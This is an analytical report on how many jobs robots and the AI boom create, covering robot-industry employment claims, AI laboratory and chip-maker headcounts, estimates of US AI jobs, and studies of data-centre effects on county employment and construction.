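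Germany is a more favorable case for job creation among robot makers, because it is one of the main exporters of robots. Its robotics and automation industry employs more than 70,000 people, according to the engineering association VDMA, though this includes people who make machine vision and other automated equipment. German factories had 278,881 robots in 2024, or 449 for every 10,000 employees, according to GTAI, the country's trade and investment agency. That implies about 6.2 million manufacturing employees, so even in Germany the robotics and automation industry has only about 1 percent as many employees as manufacturing overall.

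The world's factories had 5 million robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation, which represents the robot industry, valued a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). If all robot makers had the German industry's sales per employee, about €217,000, those sales would support about 70,000 jobs, or 175,000 if installation jobs are included at the top of Leigh and Kraft's range. Chinese makers, which now supply more than half of the world's largest market, may employ more people for the same sales. But the total would have to be many times larger to approach one job for each robot in use.

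### The industry's claim of 8 to 10 million jobs

The federation has published much larger numbers. It hired Metra Martech, a British consulting firm, to study how robots affect employment. The resulting study, Gorle and Clive's *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment* (2011), credited robots with 8 to 10 million jobs worldwide.

| Source of the jobs | Jobs credited to robots |
|---|---|
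| The robot industry | 150,000 |
| Operating and supporting robots | 150,000 |
| Products that need a robot's precision or consistency | 2 to 3 million |
| Work that is too dangerous or unpleasant for people | 150,000 to 300,000 |
| Industries that would lose to low-wage countries without robots | 2 to 3 million, at least half of them already counted above |
| Distributing and selling new products | 3 to 5 million |

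Robot makers account for less than 2 percent of the total, so even the industry's own study places nearly all of the jobs among users and the businesses that sell the users' products.

Gorle and Clive estimated what share of each industry's jobs would not exist without robots, then multiplied it by the industry's employment. For the car industry, they took 10 to 15 percent of 10 to 12 million jobs, which gave 1 to 1.5 million. They had no statistics for these shares, which they called "controversial", and relied on their own judgement and the views of 18 experts from the federation's membership. They claimed only that the totals were "likely to be of the right order of magnitude".

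The estimate is seriously flawed because it is a gross count, with nothing subtracted for the people robots replaced. Tobe (2013), in *Do Industrial Robots Really Have A Positive Impact On Employment?*, criticised this omission and called the figures for jobs in distribution and sales unsubstantiated. Tobe edited a robotics news site and helped to found a stock index of robot companies, so he had no obvious reason to be hostile. He still accepted the consultants' later forecast of 2 to 3.5 million new jobs by 2020.

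Gorle and Clive also counted a job that stayed in one country as a new job for the world. They included a car job if it "would not exist at that location" without robots. But if a German factory had moved to a country with lower wages, workers there would have done the work, possibly in greater numbers and with fewer machines.

Finally, many of the products might have existed without robots. The 3 to 5 million jobs in distribution and sales come mainly from electronic goods such as mobile phones and games consoles. One expert whom Gorle and Clive consulted thought that manufacturers would have produced most successful products, including phones, anyway.

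The International Federation of Robotics presented the findings with more confidence than the consultants did. When Metra Martech updated the study in 2013, the federation's general secretary said it "proves that robots create jobs", according to Drives & Controls' *Robots 'will create 2m jobs in eight years'*. In a later rebuttal of academic research, the federation noted that employment in the American car industry, the largest user of robots, rose by 22 percent between 2013 and 2018. But car makers were still recovering from the slump of 2008 and 2009, so it is hard to tell from the rise what would have happened without robots.

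The International Federation of Robotics' *The Impact of Robots* (2026) credits automation with more than 10 million additional jobs in the European Union between 1999 and 2010. The study it cites, by Gregory, Arntz and Zierahn, measured technology that replaces routine work in general, including computers, so it is weak evidence about robots.

### Regions and industries that use robots

Studies of places that adopted robots are more informative. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries installed. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent, according to *Artificial Intelligence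 as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

If 60 percent of adults have jobs, there are about 1,670 adults for every thousand workers, so each robot eliminated three to six jobs. The total over the whole period was then roughly 360,000 to 670,000 jobs. Leigh and Kraft's generous count of jobs in the American robot industry is less than a fifth of 360,000.

The estimate has two main weaknesses. Comparing zones shows only how exposed zones did relative to others, so Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a model of trade between zones to estimate the national effect. Their measure of exposure is also rough, because places with similar industries can use very different numbers of robots. Axios' *The Midwest is America's robot capital* (2023) reported that researchers who surveyed about 35,000 manufacturers found three-quarters of American robots in 10 percent of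 the country's regions.

Graetz and Michaels (2018) found much smaller effects in *Robots at Work*, which compared 14 industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. Productivity grew faster in industries that added more robots per hour worked, mainly because they produced more rather than because they cut hours. Those industries also lowered their prices. Total hours did not fall significantly, although the share worked by low-skilled people declined. The study is evidence against large job losses in the industries that use robots, but it doesn't show that those industries gained jobs.

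In Germany, robots seem to have moved jobs from manufacturing to business services. Dauth and colleagues (2021) compared German regions between 1994 and 2014 and found that each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total. Business services gained enough jobs to make up the loss, as *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) notes. Some of the new jobs may have been at robot integrators. But the whole German robotics and automation industry could account for only about a quarter of them, even if none of its employees worked on exports.

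People already working in German factories were no more likely to lose their jobs in regions with more robots. Many changed tasks and stayed with the same employer. Factories instead cut jobs by hiring fewer young people, much as Hunt and Hunt had feared would happen in the United States.

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found that robots raised employment in Japan, which adopted them earlier than other countries. They compared industries that used different kinds of robot, whose prices fell at different speeds. When welding robots fell in price faster than assembly robots, for example, car makers gained more than electronics firms because car makers do more welding. Industries whose robots became cheaper bought more of them and also employed more people, because lower costs let them raise output.

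The same effect kept cotton mills hiring in the nineteenth century. Many of the extra customers for Japan's cars and electronics were probably abroad, so some of the jobs Japan gained may have come at the expense of factories in other countries. A study of Japan alone would not count those losses.

### Why firms with robots grow while their rivals shrink

An industry can lose jobs to robots even when the firms that buy them hire more people, as they often do. Robot makers cite this hiring as proof that robots create jobs. Suppose two firms each employ 500 people and sell 500,000 car parts a year. One installs robots that raise output per worker by 25 percent, then cuts its prices. It takes 200,000 sales from its rival, and the lower prices bring in another 50,000 from new customers. The first firm now sells 750,000 parts and needs 600 workers. The rival sells 300,000 and needs 300. The firm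 with robots has added 100 jobs and its rival has cut 200, so the industry employs 100 fewer people.

Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their employment by about 10 percent, while those that did not lost many jobs. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) identified 598 French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms also grew, but total employment in their industries fell as robots spread.

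Results for adopting firms alone therefore can't settle whether robots create jobs. Deng, Müller and colleagues (2024), whose work the federation cites, found that German plants hired 24 percent more people in the year they adopted robots, mainly engineers, technicians and managers. That figure also doesn't subtract the workers who left. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), based on a survey of American firms, found that firms using robots and other advanced technologies reported more demand for skilled workers but little or no clear change in total employment.

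Research from 2026 by Hu, Mann and Pozzoli has the same limitation. It found that Danish companies that adopt industrial robots tend to become larger, more productive and more active abroad. None of these studies covers China, where factories installed 59 percent of the world's new robots in 2025.

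## How many people work in building AI today?

Few people work for the companies that train AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading laboratories, have roughly 10,000 to 13,000 staff between them. The makers of chips, servers and electrical equipment employ far more, but many of them work on products unrelated to AI. The largest estimates, of about a million AI jobs in the United States, include many people at firms that use AI but don't build it.

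### The laboratories

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to figures from its filing to sell shares to the public (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report that Tetley (2026) summarised. Some of these jobs are outside the United States, though OpenAI's British arm averaged only 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, 2026).

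Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta both train AI models, but their AI staff are hard to separate from their other employees. Even if all the world's laboratories besides Anthropic and OpenAI had ten times as many staff as those two combined, the total would be at most about 150,000. American chip and component makers alone employ more than twice as many.

Official statistics are little help in counting the people who build AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's industry as packaged software, a category from an older classification that the US securities regulator still uses. That category groups AI laboratories with publishers of games and accounting programs.

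### What revenue per employee measures

Anthropic took in more than $6.6 million per employee in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If OpenAI has met its hiring plan, that is about $6 million per employee.

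A laboratory's sales can therefore grow much faster than its staff. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, while its personnel costs were about six times as high.

The $6.6 million worth of AI per employee also depends on the work of people at suppliers. For every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 19 cents on its own people and 55 cents on computing and infrastructure from suppliers.

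The main chip suppliers also have high revenue per employee. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, had sales of $215.9 billion in the year to January 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), or about $5.1 million for each of its 42,000 employees. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design, had sales of NT$3,809 billion in 2025 (TSMC, 2026), or at most about $1.4 million per employee. Adding up sales along the supply chain would count the same money several times, because part of what a laboratory pays for computing becomes revenue for NVIDIA and then for TSMC.

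High pay also keeps down the number of jobs at AI laboratories. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 work out to at least $1.2 million a year per employee, much of it in shares, and OpenAI's British staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025. The ratio of makers' pay to displaced workers' pay, which is part of the cost argument, is very large in AI.

If customers bought Anthropic's models only to replace clerks who cost $60,000 a year each, and paid no more than they saved in wages, sales of $6.6 million per Anthropic employee would mean at least 110 fewer clerks for each of those employees. But customers also use AI for work that nobody did before and to help existing staff do more, so revenue per employee can't be used to work out how many people AI has displaced. The calculation also leaves out jobs at Anthropic's suppliers.

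### Chips and servers

The table gives the size of four large companies in the chip industry. The first two figures come from NVIDIA's *Sustainability Report Fiscal Year 2026* and TSMC's annual report. The others come from Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* and may be a year or two old.

| Company | What it does | Employees worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Designs AI chips and systems | 42,000 |
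| TSMC | Manufactures chips | More than 90,000 |
| ASML | Builds the machines that print circuits on chips | 44,027 |
| Broadcom | Designs chips and sells business software | 37,000 |

These four companies employ about 213,000 people, but many of them do not work on AI. TSMC earned 58 percent of its 2025 revenue from high performance computing, a category that includes chips for AI, personal computers, tablets and game consoles. Another 29 percent came from smartphones. If jobs were proportional to revenue, fewer than about 52,000 of TSMC's employees would be making AI chips.

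Most of the manufacturing jobs are also far from the American offices where AI may replace people. Nine of TSMC's 14 plants are in Taiwan, and two are in the United States.

American makers of chips, electronic components and computers, including servers, employ about 466,000 people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is an upper limit on how many of these workers are building AI, since the companies' products also go into cars, phones and ordinary office computers.

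### Data labellers

Nobody has a reliable count of data labellers. The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026) cites a LinkedIn estimate that AI has created 1.3 million new roles worldwide, including data labellers, AI engineers and "forward-deployed" engineers, who adapt a model to a particular customer's needs. The estimate does not break the total down by role.

LinkedIn probably misses many data labellers. Much of the work goes to contractors, often in poorer countries, who may do it for a few hours a week and have little reason to list it on a professional profile. A headcount can also exaggerate the amount of work when labellers are part-time. If 10,000 people each label data for eight hours a week, they do the work of about 2,000 full-time employees.

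The laboratories' own staff figures also exclude contractors, so a company with 5,300 employees may be paying many more people indirectly. Labelling is the part of AI production where low pay could let companies employ many people, though many of the jobs are out of reach of displaced American or European office workers.

### How The Economist reached one million

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* estimated in September 2026 that AI had created around one million jobs in the United States. It reported that five industries central to building data centres, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, had gained about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than if they had grown as fast as construction and manufacturing generally. Professions close to AI, including engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists, had gained about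 730,000 more since 2022 than if they had grown as fast as professional employment as a whole.

Both figures come from the same kind of sum:

*jobs above trend = jobs now − (jobs at the start × growth of the comparison group)*

Suppose a group of industries had 2 million jobs in 2023 and has 2.3 million now, while jobs in a comparison group grew by 5 percent. At that rate the industries would have 2.1 million jobs, so they are 200,000 above trend. If the comparison group had grown by only 2 percent, the industries would be 260,000 above trend with the same number of jobs. The method measures the difference in growth between the two groups, so anything that affects growth in either one can change the result.

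The Economist acknowledged that improvements to the power grid and the building of other factories also contributed to growth in the five industries, and that AI "will not have created every single one" of the professional jobs. But the two figures add up to 1.05 million, so a total of one million seems to allow almost nothing for other causes. If AI were responsible for half of each gap, the total would be about 525,000.

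### Other reasons for the gap in construction and equipment

The spending behind the 320,000 jobs is large. The Economist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States spends roughly $500 billion a year more on chips, servers, data centres, cooling and power than it did in 2022. It is harder to say how much of such spending is for AI. Investment by the largest cloud companies has become a standard measure of the boom, but the Federal Reserve (2026) warned that its level is hard to interpret because it includes projects unrelated to AI.

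The comparison group can also distort the result. If high interest rates slow house building, construction as a whole grows more slowly and the five industries rise further above trend, even if AI has added no jobs in them.

Some workers may also have moved from one kind of construction work to another. Hourly pay rose by more than 13 percent in electrical-equipment manufacturing and by nearly 8 percent among electrical contractors in the year to June 2026, which suggests that employers were competing for scarce workers. If 50,000 people left house builders to work for electrical contractors and equipment factories, the five industries would gain 50,000 jobs relative to trend, but total employment would not rise.

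The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* cites an estimate by the think tank ITIF that the AI boom created more than 110,000 construction jobs in 2024. The institute is an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration's AI policy. The estimate neither contradicts nor confirms the 320,000 figure, which covers a longer period and includes factory jobs.

### Other reasons for the gap in professional jobs

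The figure of 730,000 professional jobs is weaker. Computing occupations were growing faster than others long before modern AI, so a comparison with all professionals would probably show a gap in almost any recent decade. More than six million Americans work in computer-related occupations. If that group normally grows one percentage point a year faster than other professions, after four years it will have about 240,000 more jobs than if it had grown at their rate, which is a third of the gap. A better test would subtract the gap that opened over a similar period before 2022.

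The consulting firm Deloitte found that employment in computer and mathematical occupations rose by 16 percent between 2021 and 2022, during the hiring surge after the pandemic, but by only 5.7 percent between 2023 and the first half of 2026. For a group of six million, 5.7 percent is roughly 340,000 jobs, which is less than half of 730,000 even before subtracting any trend growth.

The rest must come from engineers outside computing, from hiring in 2022 and early 2023, or from differences between the surveys. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI can explain little of the hiring before then. The surveys are imprecise and the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that AI accounts for much less than the full 730,000.

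The million is also a gross figure. The Economist compares it with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI, which leaves out people never hired.

### Counts based on LinkedIn profiles

Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, estimates that about 1 percent of professional jobs, or around one million positions, would not exist without AI. The preliminary research, reported by The Economist, uses a database of career histories, mostly from LinkedIn, and counts jobs both at AI companies and elsewhere.

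One percent comes to a million only if there are 100 million professional jobs, well over half of all American jobs, so the definition of "professional" must be very broad. If it covered only the roughly 70 million people in management and professional occupations, 1 percent would be 700,000.

Levanon's share is higher in computer occupations and the life sciences, at 4 to 5 percent. Among six million computer workers, that would be 240,000 to 300,000 AI jobs. This is another reason to doubt that AI created most of the 730,000 professional jobs above trend. However, The Economist's method could also count programmers whom firms hired because AI made software cheaper to write, and Levanon's definition would exclude them if their jobs could exist without AI.

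LinkedIn's analysis found roughly 640,000 new AI-specific jobs and nearly half a million new data-centre jobs in the United States between 2023 and 2025. It found more than 600,000 new data-centre jobs worldwide, which would put about four-fifths of them in the United States. The true share is probably lower, so the figures may reflect where people use LinkedIn as much as where the jobs are.

Job titles can also distort these counts. If a bank renames its head of data "head of AI", a search of career histories may count a new AI job even though the bank employs the same person. According to LinkedIn, advertisements for heads of AI, directors of AI and AI engineers have roughly doubled since 2023–24, but an advertisement does not show whether the job is additional or replaces another.

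### How the counts overlap

| Count | US jobs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist, five industries | 320,000 | Growth above trend since 2023 in construction and equipment industries |
| The Economist, professions | 730,000 | Growth above trend since 2022, at any kind of employer |
| Levanon | About 1 million | Positions at AI companies, and AI-specific jobs elsewhere |
| LinkedIn, AI-specific | 640,000 | New jobs, 2023–2025 |
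| LinkedIn, data centres | Nearly 500,000 | New jobs, 2023–2025 |

The five figures add up to about 3.2 million, but the same person can be counted more than once. A software developer who joined an AI start-up in 2024 could be among the 730,000, Levanon's million and LinkedIn's 640,000. An electrician who wires data centres could be in both the first row and the last.

The two data-centre figures overlap only partly. LinkedIn finds that technicians and engineers are among the most common recent hires, and many of them run data centres after the builders have left. Similarly, IT support and operations, together with installation and maintenance, account for half of all data-centre vacancies, according to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website Indeed. Workers in IT support would mostly fall outside the five industries.

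LinkedIn's two figures add up to about 1.1 million, close to The Economist's and Levanon's totals. This agreement is weak support for any of them, because Levanon and LinkedIn use largely the same profiles and the three totals cover different jobs. Levanon counts positions that exist now, including any that began before 2023, whereas LinkedIn counts new ones. The Economist includes factory and construction workers, who are mostly absent from Levanon's count.

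### Builders and users among the million

None of these counts separates the people who build AI from those who work at firms that use it. The Economist's estimate can be split roughly, if one accepts its total. The 320,000 jobs in construction and equipment belong to supplier industries. The best available guide to where the 730,000 professional jobs are is where software developers work. In 2024, 39 percent of developers worked in computer systems design or for software publishers, and the table assumes that the new professional jobs are spread in the same way.

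| Group | US jobs | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier industries: construction and equipment | 320,000 | 30 percent |
| Software and computer services, including AI laboratories and integrators | 285,000 | 27 percent |
| All other industries, mostly users of AI | 445,000 | 42 percent |

AI jobs are probably more concentrated in software companies than developer jobs in general. If they were twice as concentrated there, the last group would fall to about 160,000, or 15 percent. That group would include some builders, since chip companies employ software developers too.

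Some evidence suggests that the industries that use AI employ a substantial share of the people who build it. Deloitte found that payrolls in the technology sector, which it defines as five industries, have fallen since 2023, while the number of people in computer and mathematical occupations has grown. Some of the growth may have come from technology companies replacing other staff with programmers, but some probably came from banks, hospitals and manufacturers hiring their own computer specialists.

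On this split, builders and suppliers, including software and computer services, account for 58 to 85 percent of the new AI jobs, compared with 23 percent in McKinsey's count for the personal computer. One reason for the difference is that AI is still being installed, which is when makers and suppliers are busiest. Another is that McKinsey included millions of ordinary jobs in industries that use computers, whereas the count of a million AI jobs covers only construction, equipment and a few technical professions. It leaves out any paralegals or market analysts whom firms have hired because AI made their work cheaper.

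## How many lasting jobs do data centres bring?

Large data centres need thousands of workers during construction and usually between a few dozen and a few hundred once they open. The number of other jobs that appear nearby is less certain. Estimates of the gain in a typical county range from about 100 jobs to more than 4,000, and the lower estimates are based on a better comparison. Economists disagree about whether the building work adds jobs to the economy or draws workers from other construction.

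### Building a data centre and running one

The table gives the companies' own figures for three projects. The figures for Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, appear in Bahar and Wright's *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, a magazine article, and the others appear in Skinner's *How many jobs do data centers create?* (2026). Most of the job counts are minimums.

| Project | Investment | Construction jobs | Operating jobs | Construction jobs per $1 million | Operating jobs per $1 million |
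|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | $2.5 billion | 1,300 at peak | 300 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | $10 billion | 4,000 at peak | 300 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Amazon, north-west Louisiana | $18 billion | 2,250 | 750 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Each operating job therefore takes between $8 million and $33 million of investment. The El Paso project costs four times as much as the Sarpy campus but needs about the same number of people to run it. The comparison is rough, because announcements do not always make clear whether the investment includes the computers inside the building.

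Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at roughly $840 billion a year. At the rates in the table, a year of this spending would create between 25,000 and 100,000 operating jobs, or fewer if some of the money replaces old equipment.

Peak construction figures overstate the amount of work, since few sites stay at their peak for long. If the El Paso site employed an average of 2,000 people over three years, that would be 6,000 years of work, which 300 operating staff would take 20 years to match. For the county, though, building work may last longer than one project, because companies often build campuses in phases. About half of the counties that Bahar and Wright studied also went on to get more than one large data centre.

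Companies also publish much larger totals. Amazon told Skinner that its data-centre investments "supported more than 270,000 jobs" across the United States in one year, including suppliers and local businesses. Such totals usually come from input-output models, although Amazon did not describe its method. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), these models count jobs on the site, jobs at suppliers, and jobs that depend on what all these workers spend, so the result is a gross count.

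Even gross job counts can be small. A 2019 input-output study of Sarpy County estimated that one data centre supported 154 construction jobs a year and 37 operating jobs. The economist Michael Hicks reports these figures in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* and says they are less than a tenth of the gross effect of a Walmart Supercenter.

### What happens to employment in the county

Hicks tried to measure the net effect in Texas, which publishes a register of the data centres that receive its tax breaks. The study followed the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024 and compared the change in employment after a data centre opened with the change in counties without one. This method works only if both groups of counties were growing at the same rate beforehand.

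Each new data centre was associated with about 195 more jobs in commercial building construction, the only clear gain. The estimate for data processing and hosting, the industry that includes data centres, was 153 more jobs, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the wider information sector, which also covers telecoms, publishing and film, was slightly negative.

Hicks concludes that the net effect on jobs is zero, because the new jobs replace others in the same sector. Nationally, data processing has gained 256,000 jobs since 2010 while wired telecoms has lost 294,000, and some of the workers may be the same people counted under a new industry code. But the Texas estimates don't support a conclusion as strong as Hicks's. A gain of 150 jobs would be hard to detect in a large county's information sector, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there was none.

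Bahar and Wright's full paper, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, published in May 2026, reported much larger gains. It covered about 770 facilities and the 93 counties that got their first large data centre between 2008 and 2024. Employment in these counties was already growing faster, rising 13.6 percent between 2003 and 2007, compared with 7.8 percent in other counties. In a simple comparison, data centres therefore appeared to raise private-sector employment by 15 percent.

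To correct for this, Bahar and Wright compared each host county with a synthetic control, a weighted average of counties that had no large data centre. They chose the weights so that the control's employment followed the same path as the host's before the data centre opened. Any gap that appeared afterwards was their estimate of the effect.

By this method, private employment was 4 to 5 percent higher six years after the first data centre opened, an increase about a third as large as the simple estimate. Construction employment was 11 percent higher and information employment 22 percent higher. The median county had about 4,400 extra jobs in total.

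That is a lot of jobs for buildings with 50 to 200 operating staff each. Two of the paper's checks also suggest that the method did not remove all of the earlier growth. The gain in total employment was about the same in counties with one large data centre as in those with four or more, although more data centres should bring more jobs. In a separate test based on where high-voltage power lines already ran, the places best suited to data centres also gained jobs in manufacturing and finance, which have no obvious connection to data centres.

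### The revised estimate

Bahar and Wright have since replaced these results. Their revised brief, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, covers about 1,500 facilities and compares the places that got them with the intended locations of 52 data centres that companies announced and then cancelled. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecoms, while wages did not change.

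These gains amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. The figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 4,400, which covered all private employers, but the brief no longer reports a rise in total private employment.

Places where projects were cancelled are a better comparison because companies chose them for the same reasons, such as cheap land, power and fibre. But a sample of 52 is small, and companies did not cancel projects at random. If they dropped projects where the local economy had weakened, the comparison exaggerates the gains.

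The revised figure is close to Hicks's 153 jobs in data processing. Hicks suspects offsetting losses in telecoms, but Bahar and Wright found growth there.

Bahar and Wright also examined which industries grow near data centres. They distinguish hyperscale sites, which companies such as Amazon and Google build for their own use, from colocation sites, whose owners rent space to other firms. Their note *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (May 2026) found that "other information services", mainly internet publishing and web search, grew by 49 percent in counties with hyperscale sites and shrank by 4 percent in counties with only colocation sites.

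They then looked at job advertisements around 99 hyperscale sites. After a site opened, advertisements from other data-processing firms rose by 184 percent within 5 kilometres. Those from streaming and media firms rose by 133 percent at 5 to 10 kilometres, and those from web-search firms by 59 percent at 10 to 25 kilometres. Bahar and Wright take this as a sign that internet firms move close to the computing they use.

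The evidence for that is weak. Web-search advertisements fell by 41 percent at 5 to 10 kilometres and media advertisements fell by 27 percent within 5 kilometres, so the pattern may be partly chance. Some estimates are based on fewer than 20 data centres. The note also found strong telecoms growth around colocation sites, which the revised brief did not find.

### Cities and rural counties

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data centre with similar counties that had none. Employment was 0.9 percent higher on average in the first three years and about 3.5 percent higher in the longer term. The gain was 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones.

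According to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, cities already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, while rural sites often have fewer than 100 permanent staff and bring in specialists from outside the county.

Bahar and Wright's May paper found the opposite, with gains of 5.6 percent in the smaller half of its counties and 3.3 percent in the larger half. The two studies used different cutoffs between small and large counties, which may explain part of the conflict. But a gain of 4.1 percent in a county with 200,000 jobs would be 8,200 jobs, which again seems too many for one data centre. Metropolitan counties that attract data centres may simply have been growing faster than the counties Yue and Zeng compared them with.

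Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to get around this problem with a shift-share design. They predicted the growth of each county's data-centre business using its distance from long-distance fibre lines and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, neither of which later local growth could have influenced. They multiplied these by the growth of data-centre revenue abroad, and compared employment in 1995 with employment in later years.

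By 2020, a county with roughly 2.7 times as much data-centre revenue had 3.9 percent more jobs. The effect on construction was many times larger in 2005 and 2010 than in 2015 and 2020, as one would expect if most of the building came early. In comparisons within the same state, the gain in total employment fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant, and the construction gain disappeared, but data-processing employment still rose clearly.

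A county's college population in 1980 is a doubtful basis for the prediction, because places with many graduates have grown faster for reasons unrelated to data centres. Another version of the estimate implied that having any data centre raised a county's employment by about 19 percent, which is hard to believe. Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced the college measure with the terrain along possible fibre routes and the points where a site can connect to the network. They still find lasting gains in total employment, and construction gains that are larger in the early years.

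| Study | Comparison | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks | Texas counties with and without data centres | No clear gain overall; 195 building jobs per data centre |
| Bahar and Wright, May 2026 | 93 counties and their synthetic twins | +4 to 5 percent, about 4,400 jobs |
| Bahar and Wright, revised | Places with completed and cancelled projects | 100 to 200 jobs in data processing and telecoms |
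| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after their first data centre | +3.5 percent; negligible in less populous counties |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties with more and less predicted growth | +3.9 percent by 2020 for 2.7 times the revenue |

Most of the disagreement is about how fast these counties would have grown without the data centres. The studies also measure different things. Hicks estimates the effect of each additional data centre, while Bahar and Wright's May paper and Yue and Zeng estimate the effect of a first one and of any that follow it. All of them rely largely on data centres built before the current AI boom, so they may understate the construction work on today's much larger sites.

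### Jobs that move from one county to another

A county study can't easily show whether new jobs are additional or have moved from elsewhere. If 100 electricians leave jobs in one county to build a data centre in another, the first county loses 100 jobs and the second gains 100. A comparison of the two shows a difference of 200, although the total has not changed.

In their May paper, Bahar and Wright tested whether data centres take jobs from neighbouring counties. Employment in 155 counties next to hyperscale sites rose slightly for three years and then returned to about where it would otherwise have been, so the neighbours did not seem to lose jobs. Across whole commuting zones, total employment was 1.7 percent higher after six years.

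Construction employment was 11 percent higher in the host county but only 0.3 percent higher in the commuting zone, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gain may be too small to see in a larger area, or the crews may have come from other sites nearby. The test also can't detect workers from further away, and travelling crews are common on large construction projects.

### Do data centres crowd out other construction?

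Peck (2026) reports in *Data center boom stays red-hot* that American data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105 billion in October 2026 and has exceeded office construction since April 2025. Most other kinds of construction have declined.

Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, argues that the growth in data-centre building is connected to the fall in other construction. Adjusted for costs, spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13 percent over the year. Spending on factories fell by 22 percent, and on offices and warehouses by 13 percent each. The economy was already near full employment, so data-centre builders had to compete for workers who already had jobs. Inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target, so the extra demand also raised interest rates, which made houses and other buildings more expensive to finance.

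There is good evidence that data centres compete with other building projects for workers. Building costs in the main data-centre markets are rising at about twice the national rate, according to Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, and some other projects face delays because they can't find electricians and other specialists. *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce* (Once, 2026) reports the firm's warning that housebuilders could run short of crews. In *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026), the chief economist of a builders' association said that other projects were "being held back".

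But data centres probably can't explain the whole decline. *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that data-centre construction grew by 73 percent over the year to August 2026, while other private construction fell by about $88 billion a year. It notes that these figures do not show what caused the fall. If data-centre construction was then running at about $100 billion a year, it had grown by roughly $42 billion. Even if every extra dollar had displaced a dollar of other building, that would account for only about half of the fall.

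Higher interest rates could account for more, but offices have also lost tenants to remote work, and factory building had boomed earlier in the decade with the help of federal subsidies. Oxford Economics also says that the weak housing market has eased the shortage of skilled workers, so some electricians on data-centre sites might otherwise have had less work.

Defenders of data centres dismiss the argument. Steve Moore, a conservative commentator, wrote in *Data Centers Are Now Biggest Source of New Blue-Collar Jobs* (2026) that Furman's own chart shows that data centres are the key to American reindustrialisation. The chart shows data-centre building rising while other building falls, which we would expect whether data centres had rescued a weak industry or weakened the rest of it. Bolt (2026), in *Critics Said AI Data Centers Don't Create Enough Jobs*, objects that critics used to complain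 of too few jobs and now complain of too many. Both complaints can be right, since a data centre can cause a shortage of electricians for three years and then employ few people.

Employment figures give the defenders some support. Construction was adding jobs in August 2026, and a bank economist quoted in Axios' *The comeback of a rate-sensitive America* (2026) credited the data-centre boom. If the economist is right, data centres did more than take workers from other sites. The building unions also think the jobs are worth defending. Bernstein and Bloom, who favour a pause, report in *The Data Center Pause We Need* (2026) that unions and trade groups have threatened to withhold support from candidates who oppose the projects.

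Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the net effect on jobs of data-centre investment above its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this extra investment had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 170,000 people. The effect is small mainly because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, chiefly computers.

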